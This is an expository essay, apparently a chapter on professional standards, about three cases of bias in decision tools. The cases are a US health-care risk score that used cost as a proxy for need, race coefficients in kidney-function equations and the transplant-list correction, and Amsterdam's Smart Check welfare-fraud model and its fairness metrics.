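Large health systems and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Patients get attention from dedicated nurses, help coordinating treatment, and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to give the places to the patients who would benefit most.

Databases don't record how much a patient would benefit from the programme. To estimate that, an analyst would have to predict the patient's health both with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they predict need instead, which is easier. But databases don't record need either, so the developers used cost as a proxy label for it and predicted how much money each patient's care would cost in the following year.

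The tool worked in four steps.

1. It took in a year of a patient's insurance claims, which recorded age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers deliberately left out race.
2. It applied a model that the developers had fitted to past data, in which they could see what patients with similar claims went on to cost.
3. It gave the patient a risk score, which was in effect a forecast of next year's total medical spending.
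4. The hospital ranked its patients by score. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient was above the 55th, it sent information to the patient's primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

The developers had good reasons to choose cost. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, so spending follows illness fairly closely, and insurers already record it in dollars. Ziad Obermeyer, the study's lead author, said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost efficiently sums up a person's many health needs and that analysts do not have to clean the data first. The programmes were also partly meant to save money.

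### What the researchers found

Outsiders who study commercial software can usually see only its results, but Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and had the tool's scores, the data behind them, the quantity it predicted, and records of what happened to the patients afterwards. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified themselves as Black and 43,539 whom they classed as White. All were in primary care at some point between 2013 and 2015, and all had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the findings.

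The researchers compared each patient's score with the number of chronic conditions the patient had in the year the score was meant to forecast. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. These counts included only conditions that doctors had diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients. Based on earlier long-term research, the difference in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, implied a 30% difference in death rates.

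The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected places on the programme. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure probably overstates what a better tool could have achieved. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no tool knows in advance, and it replaced White patients only with Black ones, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff never moved up. The researchers' later experiments with real predictions produced smaller changes. They also measured only who was eligible for help, not whether those who missed out got worse. If the programmes work as well as health systems generally believe, some very sick people missed useful care,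 but these data don't show how much that harmed them.

### Accurate for cost, biased for health

A score is *calibrated* across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With *R* for the score and *Y* for the outcome, this means

E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black]

where E stands for the average of *Y* among people in that group with that score. The answer depends on what one puts in for *Y*. When Obermeyer and colleagues used the next year's cost, the tool did well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When they used illness, the tool failed the same test.

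Both results are possible because the American health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In this sample, the difference was $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. The causes the researchers suggest include discrimination, a distrust of doctors that has historical reasons, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work even with insurance.

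An invented example shows how this gets into the score. Suppose a health system spends $3,000 a year per chronic condition on each White patient and $2,000 per condition on each Black patient. Its tool predicts each patient's cost perfectly, and the care programme has three places for four patients.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Next year's cost, and so the score | Place if chosen by cost | Place if chosen by illness |
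|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, White | 4 | $12,000 | yes | yes |
| Beth, Black | 6 | $12,000 | yes | yes |
| Carol, White | 3 | $9,000 | yes | no |
| Dora, Black | 4 | $8,000 | no | yes |

Every cost prediction in the table is correct. Anna and Beth have the same score and go on to cost the same, so the tool is calibrated for cost, but Beth has two more conditions than Anna. Carol gets the last available place, although Dora is sicker than Carol and just as ill as Anna.

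The same arithmetic holds for any score. If a health system spends *s* dollars per condition on a group, members of that group with a score of *r* dollars have *r*/*s* conditions on average. For a score of $12,000, that gives 12,000/3,000 = 4 conditions for White patients and 12,000/2,000 = 6 for Black patients. The gap comes entirely from the difference in spending per condition. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Developers therefore cannot close the gap with more data or a better model of cost. Leaving out race doesn't close it either, because the costs the model predicts already reflect the unequal spending.

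This makes the fault harder to find than the one in commercial face analysis. A careful developer who had learned from *Gender Shades* to test each group separately, but used cost as the measure, would have found that the tool worked about equally well for both groups. Comparing each group's share of the patients above the threshold would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the tool might have seemed to favour them. But they were sicker on average and should have had an even larger share.

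### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and again none used race as an input. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

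| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the label was chronic conditions instead of total cost, the share of Black patients among those the model selected was nearly twice as high. The selected patients also accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness. All three models performed respectably on all three outcomes, so a developer who looked only at overall performance would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label.

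Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they barely corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of people at each level of risk but picked them at random, the share would have been 18.3%, and by the study's own test the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have raised the share to 26.9%.

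The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing this analysis. The company repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the bias. By one measure, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tested a correction that kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The company had not yet put the new label into its product, and the researchers agreed to keep working with the company, unpaid, towards a later version.

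### How far this was accepted practice

Predicting cost was clearly customary. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the tool as one of the largest and most typical of its class. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer and colleagues write that the cost label "reflects the industry-wide approach" and that the methods used to build the tool "are standard". Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had developed similar algorithms, and academics had described the approach in the research literature.

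Some evidence also suggests that the field endorsed the practice as well as following it. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. One can dispute whether this was generally accepted best practice in the ACM's sense, because an evaluation is not quite a recommendation and the Society may not have been thinking about how to ration nurses' time. But a manufacturer who wanted to do better by the profession's measure would have made its cost predictions more accurate, which would not have helped Dora.

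Becker needed an example in which developers followed a practice their field endorsed and people still lost out. The health algorithm comes much closer to this than Amazon's résumé software, which the company's own engineers found inadequate. It is also a better example than *Gender Shades*, because the researchers who studied the algorithm could see how the manufacturer had built it and which people it put at a disadvantage.

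However, researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, and this knowledge could have prevented the problem. The finding came from health care research, and a developer could be fully competent at prediction without having heard of it.

### Whether cost was a defensible choice

The manufacturer could answer that it had chosen a sensible label for a programme meant to control costs. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since the patients with the highest future costs might well offer the greatest savings. No measure of health is perfect either. A count of chronic conditions treats mild arthritis the same as advanced heart failure, unless someone decides how to weight them.

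But the tool's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. Even for a hospital that cared only about money, total cost was not obviously the best thing to predict. The researchers point to evidence that care management does not lower spending overall. It mainly prevents emergencies that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. So the savings have to come from avoidable costs, and the model trained on avoidable cost found 21.5% of them, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. It also selected a larger share of Black patients. Avoidable cost may still not be the best target, because the patients with the most expensive emergencies may not be the ones whose emergencies a nurse can prevent, and none of the three labels measured which emergencies were preventable in this way.

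Cost was therefore a reasonable place to start. Failing to compare the finished scores with illness is much harder to defend. An analyst needed each patient's score, race and number of chronic conditions, all of which the hospital already held, and then had to plot one line for each racial group. The manufacturer evidently had the necessary data too, since it repeated the analysis on several million patients when asked.

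The long-known gap in spending was a specific reason to run this check, even though no company can run every check that a critic might later think of. Under Hand's formula, the burden would have been some of an analyst's time and perhaps the cost of a new label, weighed against the risk of overlooking seriously ill people at every hospital that bought the product. A judge applying the formula would probably have found the omission careless. A manager who read the ACM's sentence on best practice as an upper limit could have excused it, because the standard evaluation compared scores with cost.

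### Practice and law since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that other manufacturers would copy the correction, because many people regarded this manufacturer as an industry leader. They also warned that its willingness to cooperate might not be typical. Obermeyer told Scientific American that developers should run a basic set of audits before a product "touches a real patient". When the magazine asked about the findings, eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

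It is unclear how much the industry has changed since then. Companies generally keep these tools proprietary, so patients and outside researchers cannot easily find out whether a given risk score is still a forecast of spending. Some manufacturers may now routinely check the labels their algorithms are trained to predict, though federal rules on discrimination do not specifically require it.

The most relevant rule dates from 2024, when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) covers any tool that a hospital or insurer uses "to support clinical decision-making". The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained the regulations in a letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the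 Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), which lists risk prediction and resource allocation among such uses, so the regulations appear to cover a care management score.

Since July 2024, the regulations have barred the hospitals and insurers they cover from discriminating through such tools. Since 1 May 2025, they have also required these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that using them will discriminate. The HHS Office for Civil Rights judges those efforts case by case, considering among other things an organisation's size, the information available to it, and whether it has a process for evaluating its tools. This standard is closer to reasonable care than to accepted practice, so a large hospital could not safely defend itself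 by saying that every other hospital buys similar scores.

The added duties start from a tool's inputs, so they can miss a fault in what the tool predicts. They suit cases in which someone has written race into a clinical formula, as in older equations for kidney function. The cost tool left race out. It did use age and sex, so a hospital would still have to identify it, but the HHS Office for Civil Rights wrote that age is more likely to have a sound clinical purpose and may not need extensive mitigation. A hospital could review both inputs conscientiously and never ask what the score predicts. The office also suggested testing whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race, but this tool had no such measurement. It also suggested auditing tools in real use, which could catch the fault if the auditors compared scores with illness.

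When the regulations appeared, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) made the related criticism that they did not directly address implicit bias, which it believed causes much of the bias in health care AI. The duties fall on the organisations that use a tool, but the manufacturer usually chooses the label.

These provisions were still in force in mid-2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the affected passages, which do not include the section on decision tools.

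More important for proxy labels, HHS announced in July 2026 that it had ended liability for "disparate impact", where a practice disadvantages one group without anyone intending it, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, the department removed, among other things, a ban on selection criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race.

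LeadingAge reads this change as limited to Title VI. Its effect under Section 1557 is less clear. A week before the change, eCFR displayed a version of the Section 1557 regulations that required hospitals to obey the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations. The ban on discriminatory effects no longer applies to hospitals through that requirement. Section 1557 still has its own general ban on discrimination, and lawyers can argue about whether it covers unintended effects.

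The cost label is that kind of case, since the manufacturer had excluded race from the algorithm and Obermeyer and colleagues treat the bias as inadvertent. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, but only together with other evidence of intentional discrimination.

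## The race coefficient in kidney function equations

The makers of the cost tool left race out, and a proxy label biased its scores anyway. American laboratories, by contrast, spent about two decades using kidney function equations that openly raised a patient's result if the patient was Black. These equations are short statistical formulas, not machine learning. Researchers fitted them to data from a few thousand people, and laboratory software then applied them to patients' blood tests. They matter to Becker's argument because the profession endorsed them much more clearly than it endorsed the cost label. National clinical guidelines recommended them, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a hospital group's summary of the research. A laboratory that used them was following generally accepted best practice as well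 as custom.

### From a blood test to a place in the queue

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the number of millilitres the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. Measuring it directly requires infusing a marker substance into a vein and taking timed blood and urine samples. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes this as laborious, costly and often impractical. Doctors therefore usually rely on an estimate, the eGFR, which laboratories calculate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The kidneys remove creatinine, so it builds up in the blood when they are failing. Its level also depends on muscle mass, diet and some drugs, and the equations use age and sex to allow for part of that variation.

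The most common American equation before 2021 came from a research group called CKD-EPI, which published it in 2009. The US government's kidney research institute still lists it for reference in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. For a man with *S* milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, where *S* is above 0.9, it is

eGFR = 141 × (*S* / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if he is Black)

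where ^ means "to the power of". An older formula, the MDRD equation, dates from 1999. Its usual form had a multiplier of 1.210, which became 1.212 in a recalibrated version. Laboratories typically printed two results, one for patients who identified as Black and one for everyone else, as a kidney specialist explained in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026).

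The multiplier's effect was clearest on the transplant waiting list. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start to gain waiting time once their eGFR is 20 or below, and waiting time largely decides who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor. Suppose two 45-year-old men, one Black and one White, each have a creatinine level of 3.8. The 2009 equation gives the White man an eGFR of 18. For the Black man, it multiplies that 18 by 1.159 to get 20.9, so he gains no waiting time. The table also shows their results under the MDRD equation and the race-free equation that replaced both in 2021.

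| Equation | White man | Black man | Who gains waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD, recalibrated | 17.3 | 21.0 | the White man |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 18.0 | 20.9 | the White man |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 | both |

Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient's estimate before the multiplier had to fall to about 17.3 for him to reach the threshold. If it fell by two points a year, he would start waiting some 16 months after a White patient with identical blood tests. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, found the same effect in 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease, who reached the threshold sooner when the researchers left the coefficient out.

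### Why the equations included race

The MDRD equation came from data on 1,628 patients in a study of diet and kidney disease, whose GFR had been measured directly. It was fitted to 1,070 of them and tested on the other 558. Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than White participants of the same age and sex whose kidneys filtered equally well, so a formula without race would have underestimated Black participants' kidney function. Ten years later, the CKD-EPI group found a similar pattern in its pooled data. Among people with the same creatinine, age and sex, measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher in Black participants, so the group's equation multiplies the estimate for Black patients by 1.159.

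The coefficient began with a real difference in the data, but the explanation for it was poorly supported. The MDRD researchers wrote that Black people have greater muscle mass on average, but Mohottige and colleagues point out that the studies cited for this claim used convenience samples and unvalidated ways of measuring muscle. Study staff also assigned each participant's race by skin colour. The CKD-EPI group got many of its Black participants from a single trial of people with high blood pressure, none of whom had diabetes and nearly half of whom earned less than $15,000 a year. Diet or poverty may have accounted for some of the difference.

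Later tests abroad counted against the biological explanation. The equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and the coefficient substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. Evidently, not all Black people shared whatever raised creatinine in the American participants.

Mohottige and colleagues write that people saw the MDRD equation as an advance for equity, because its developers had included Black patients and women. An equation from 1976 that many doctors still used was based on 249 Canadian men whose race nobody had recorded. The MDRD developers had also compared their estimates with measured kidney function in each group, so it would be wrong to attribute the coefficient to indifference. Their comparison is close to the check that the cost tool's manufacturer failed to make, but it showed only that the groups differed,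 not why. The coefficient then treated the difference as a fixed fact about every Black patient.

### The new standard

By the profession's own account, medical students and trainees led the challenge. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, the main American organisations for kidney patients and kidney specialists, set up a joint task force. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that some people thought dropping race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought dividing people into Black and non-Black was itself unscientific. The task force considered 26 ways of estimating GFR and narrowed them to five.

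On 23 September 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology urged every US laboratory to adopt a new CKD-EPI equation, which its developers had fitted to the old data without race (*New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*, 2021). They also asked doctors to make more use of cystatin C, a protein that gives a second estimate of kidney function and depends less on muscle and diet than creatinine does.

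The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for the American waiting list, went further and prohibited transplant centres from using any formula that included race from 27 July 2022. The ban did not help Black patients who were already on the list and had joined it late. On 5 December 2022 the OPTN's board therefore voted unanimously to restore the waiting time they had lost, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

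The correction took effect on 5 January 2023. Each centre had to search its records for a past test that put a Black patient above 20 with the race multiplier but at 20 or below without it. If staff found one, the OPTN moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test. Centres had until 3 January 2024 to review everyone on their lists. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, confirms that they must still review each new candidate in the same way.

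### What the correction achieved

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues measured the results in a March 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used an interrupted time series, which tests whether the level or trend of an outcome changes when a policy takes effect. The data covered 181,314 people on the waiting list, of whom 56,344 were Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a correction. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years.

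When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, but the rate among everyone else also declined, so this does not suggest that the policy's effect was fading. An earlier paper by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, compared the 14 months before the change with the 14 months after. It also found a significant rise in transplants from deceased donors among Black candidates, but not among similar candidates of other races. It found no such difference in deaths on the waiting list. The measured benefit so far is greater access to transplants, and nobody has yet shown that the policy lengthened lives.

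Khazanchi's team found no significant change in the transplant rate of other candidates, although the credit moved Black candidates up the queue without adding any kidneys. There were about 2.2 times as many other candidates as Black candidates, so if each additional transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for someone else, the others' rate would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so a one-for-one trade is unlikely but a smaller loss is possible. The total number of transplants was growing during these years, which probably reduced the competition.

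The study was not an experiment, and something else could have changed for Black candidates in January 2023. But the rise came when the policy began, and other groups did not share it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 corrected candidates received a kidney during the study, but many of them would have received one eventually without the credit.

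### Patients who got nothing back

Nobody knows how many eligible people received no correction. A patient counts as eligible only when a centre finds the old test result, so those whose results are lost are never counted. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received a correction, which was less than he had expected. The study's own totals give 37%, so the two figures probably use different counts of candidates. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports a separate national study in which Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found that centres had obtained corrections for 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year.

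Not all of the remaining two thirds were wronged. Some had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so no earlier test could have qualified them. But both researchers suspect that some centres were better than others at finding old results.

Obayemi and colleagues followed the process at the largest transplant centre in Illinois, which had 274 Black patients to review. Staff obtained corrections for 109 of them, averaging 2.7 years. Of the other 165 patients, 26 already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. The remaining 104 had no qualifying result in the centre's own records. Some may never have had one, while others may have had one at an emergency department or independent laboratory whose records the centre could not see. Two other centres had obtained corrections for 26% and 54.3% of their patients, a gap that is hard to explain by medical differences alone.

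In 2025 an OPTN committee proposed that centres write down which sources they search and tell every candidate the outcome. Several centres objected to the extra work of notifying people they had already listed. None of this helps patients who died before 2023, or those whose doctors referred them so late that they never joined the list.

### The new equation's own errors

Some scientists object that the new equation replaced one bias with another. Its developers tested it on 4,050 people whose GFR other researchers had measured directly, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error of each method in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

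| Method | Black participants | Everyone else | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 equation, multiplier simply dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 equation | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 equation with creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

By this measure, the new creatinine equation more than doubled the gap between the groups, but it nearly closed the gap in another common measure, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. That share rose from 85.1% to 87.2% for Black participants and fell from 89.5% to 86.5% for everyone else. Which equation is fairer depends partly on which measure one cares about.

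Errors in either direction can harm patients, because doctors lower the dose of some drugs, or withhold them, when a patient's kidneys are weak. If the estimate is too low, a Black patient may go without a useful drug or be diagnosed with kidney disease they don't have. If it is too high, a White or Asian patient may get a drug that is unsafe for their kidneys, or learn of the disease late. The developers projected that about 600,000 more Black adults in the United States would count as having chronic kidney disease, and about three million fewer adults of other races. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, puts the number of non-Black adults who would lose the diagnosis at 5.51 million. Williams argues that the old formulas treated the races equally in the way that mattered, because they led to the same treatment for the same measured GFR.

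That argument is reasonable for the data researchers used to fit the old equation, where the equation was unbiased in both groups. It is weaker for the later test, where the equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function by more than everyone else's. The test also provides little evidence about transplants, because only 14 of its Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. The median errors therefore come mostly from people with much healthier kidneys than anyone near the threshold of 20.

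Using cystatin C is the least disputed solution. Adding it brought the gap back to about 3 without using race, and *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, cites a second research team that also found race irrelevant to the accuracy of estimates from cystatin C. European experts agree on cystatin C, but their federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation without the multiplier, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. The federation's stated reason is that Europe has fewer Black residents, but in the American test this method had the largest error for Black participants. A programmer looking for the generally accepted equation would therefore find different ones in the United States and Europe.

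### Following the guideline in 2015

A programmer who wrote a hospital laboratory's reporting software in 2015 using the 2009 equation with its multiplier would have fully satisfied the ACM's sentence on best practice. The software would also have helped to keep Black patients off the waiting list. Becker's second premise depends on cases like this. The multiplier was formally endorsed but still unsafe, because the patients it delayed lost years in a queue where some people die.

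A programmer who distrusted the multiplier could still have done harm by deleting it. Some hospitals did delete it before the task force reported. This would have brought Black patients onto the waiting list sooner, but the later test suggests that it would also have made their estimates less accurate overall, which makes drug dosing riskier. To find a better equation, researchers needed measured GFR from thousands of people, and patients, doctors and statisticians then had to argue about which errors mattered most.

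A transplant centre could still have taken a smaller precaution by ordering a cystatin C test for Black patients whose eGFR was between 20 and about 23, the only range in which the 2009 multiplier decided whether they gained waiting time. The CKD-EPI group had published a cystatin C equation without race in 2012, and guidelines already recommended the test for confirming a doubtful result. Only a small number of people would have needed the extra blood test, and it could have spared some of them the loss of a year or more of priority.

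After the task force reported, the ACM's sentence applied to the new equation without any change of wording, and the OPTN's correction measurably benefited patients. This supports the ACM's choice to keep the rule general. But the new equation came 22 years after the MDRD equation, and the push for it began with students, who had the least say over what the field recommended.

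## Amsterdam's welfare model, built by the responsible-AI recommendations

By the time American laboratories dropped the race coefficient, plenty of published advice existed on building fair algorithms. People in the field call it "responsible AI". The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, published principles in 2019 that include making systems explainable, consulting the public and carrying out audits. The city of Amsterdam followed such advice unusually closely when it built Smart Check, a machine learning model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. In a live trial in 2023, the city found signs that the model was still biased, and it gave up the project.

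Officials had good reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes how the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The whole government resigned over the affair in 2021.

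### How the city built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the person's home unannounced. By the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, and the applicant may wait longer for money while they are under way. From 2019 the city worked on a model to replace the caseworker's initial check. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and save €2.4 million a year.

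The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It gave each application a score for how far it deserved investigation, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The city took most of the precautions that responsible-AI advice recommends:

- It chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff can see what raised a score.
- It used 15 features, among them past benefits, total assets and the number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which could stand in for ethnicity.
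- It tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.
- It tested the results for bias against several groups and, more unusually, ran the same tests on its caseworkers.
- It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and sought the views of its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved.
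- It presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, and removed some features in response to their criticism.
- It described the model in a public register, told applicants about it on the form and let them opt out, which nobody did.

In the trial on old applications, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

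### Four ways to count the same mistakes

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that took part in the joint investigation, obtained the model and its documentation from the city. Privacy law barred the city from handing over individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The tests did not exactly reproduce all of the city's earlier figures, but the results were substantively the same.

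Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results as percentages for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. For 10,000 applicants in each group, those percentages give the following numbers.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Flagged wrongly | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Missed, though worth investigating | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Rightly left alone | 2,261 | 3,928 |

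There are at least four ways to compare the groups. *Statistical parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The *false positive share* is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. The *false positive rate* divides that number by the number of people in the group who were not worth investigating, and the *false discovery rate* divides it by the number who were flagged.

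| Measure | Calculation for non-Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 5,304 / 10,000 | 53.04% | 34.58% | non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 1,768 / 10,000 | 17.68% | 13.70% | non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 1,768 / 4,029 | 43.88% | 25.86% | non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 1,768 / 5,304 | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications had nothing wrong with them, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants in the same position. But among the applicants it flagged, the Dutch had more cause to complain, because a larger share of their flags were mistaken.

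The measures give different results because 5,971 of the 10,000 non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating, compared with 4,702 of the Dutch. Suppose a better model flagged 60% of the applications that deserved investigation in each group and 30% of those that didn't. Its false positive rate would be the same for both groups, but 36% of its Dutch flags would be wrong, compared with 25% of its non-Dutch flags, because more of the non-Dutch applications deserved investigation.

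Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the false discovery rate was mainly a measure of efficiency. This choice had a cost that simple algebra brings out. If *w* is the share of a group that is worth investigating, then

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − *w*)

For non-Dutch applicants, that is 43.88% × 40.29% = 17.68%. If *w* differs between two groups, they cannot have both the same false positive share and the same false positive rate, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant. An applicant who had filled in the form correctly would probably care more about this difference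 in rates than about the difference in shares that the city chose to remove.

A sufficiently bad model can be improved on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. But no imperfect model can satisfy all four measures when *w* differs, so someone has to choose, and the field has not agreed on which to prefer. A developer told to follow generally accepted best practice would know to test for bias, but not which result counts as a pass.

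All these figures also depend on whether the human judgements behind them were right. "Worth investigating" was a proxy label, much like cost in the health algorithm, and the city admitted that its staff applied it subjectively. If staff had wrongly given that label to about one in ten of the 3,536 non-Dutch applicants whom the model appeared to flag correctly, and had made no such mistakes about Dutch applicants, the false discovery rate would also have been worse for non-Dutch applicants.

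### Reweighting

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the team could not reduce the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. In an invented example with 200 past cases, 100 involve people with a Western nationality and 100 involve people without one. Investigators judged 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones worth investigating.

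1. The developers sort the cases into four boxes by nationality and by the investigators' judgement.
2. They calculate how many cases each box would hold if nationality and the judgement were unrelated. Investigators judged half of all cases worth investigating, so the answer here is 50 in every box.
3. They divide that number by the actual number in the box, which gives the weight for each case in it.
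4. They train the model again. A mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 now counts one and a quarter times as much as before.

| Box | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

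Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions. The model never used nationality as an input, but other inputs can correlate with it. For example, if people with foreign passports tend to have registered at more addresses, a model trained on the raw cases may add points for addresses partly because investigators more often judged these people worth investigating. Weighting the cases removes the link between nationality and that judgment, so addresses add points only to the extent that they predict the judgment among people of the same background.

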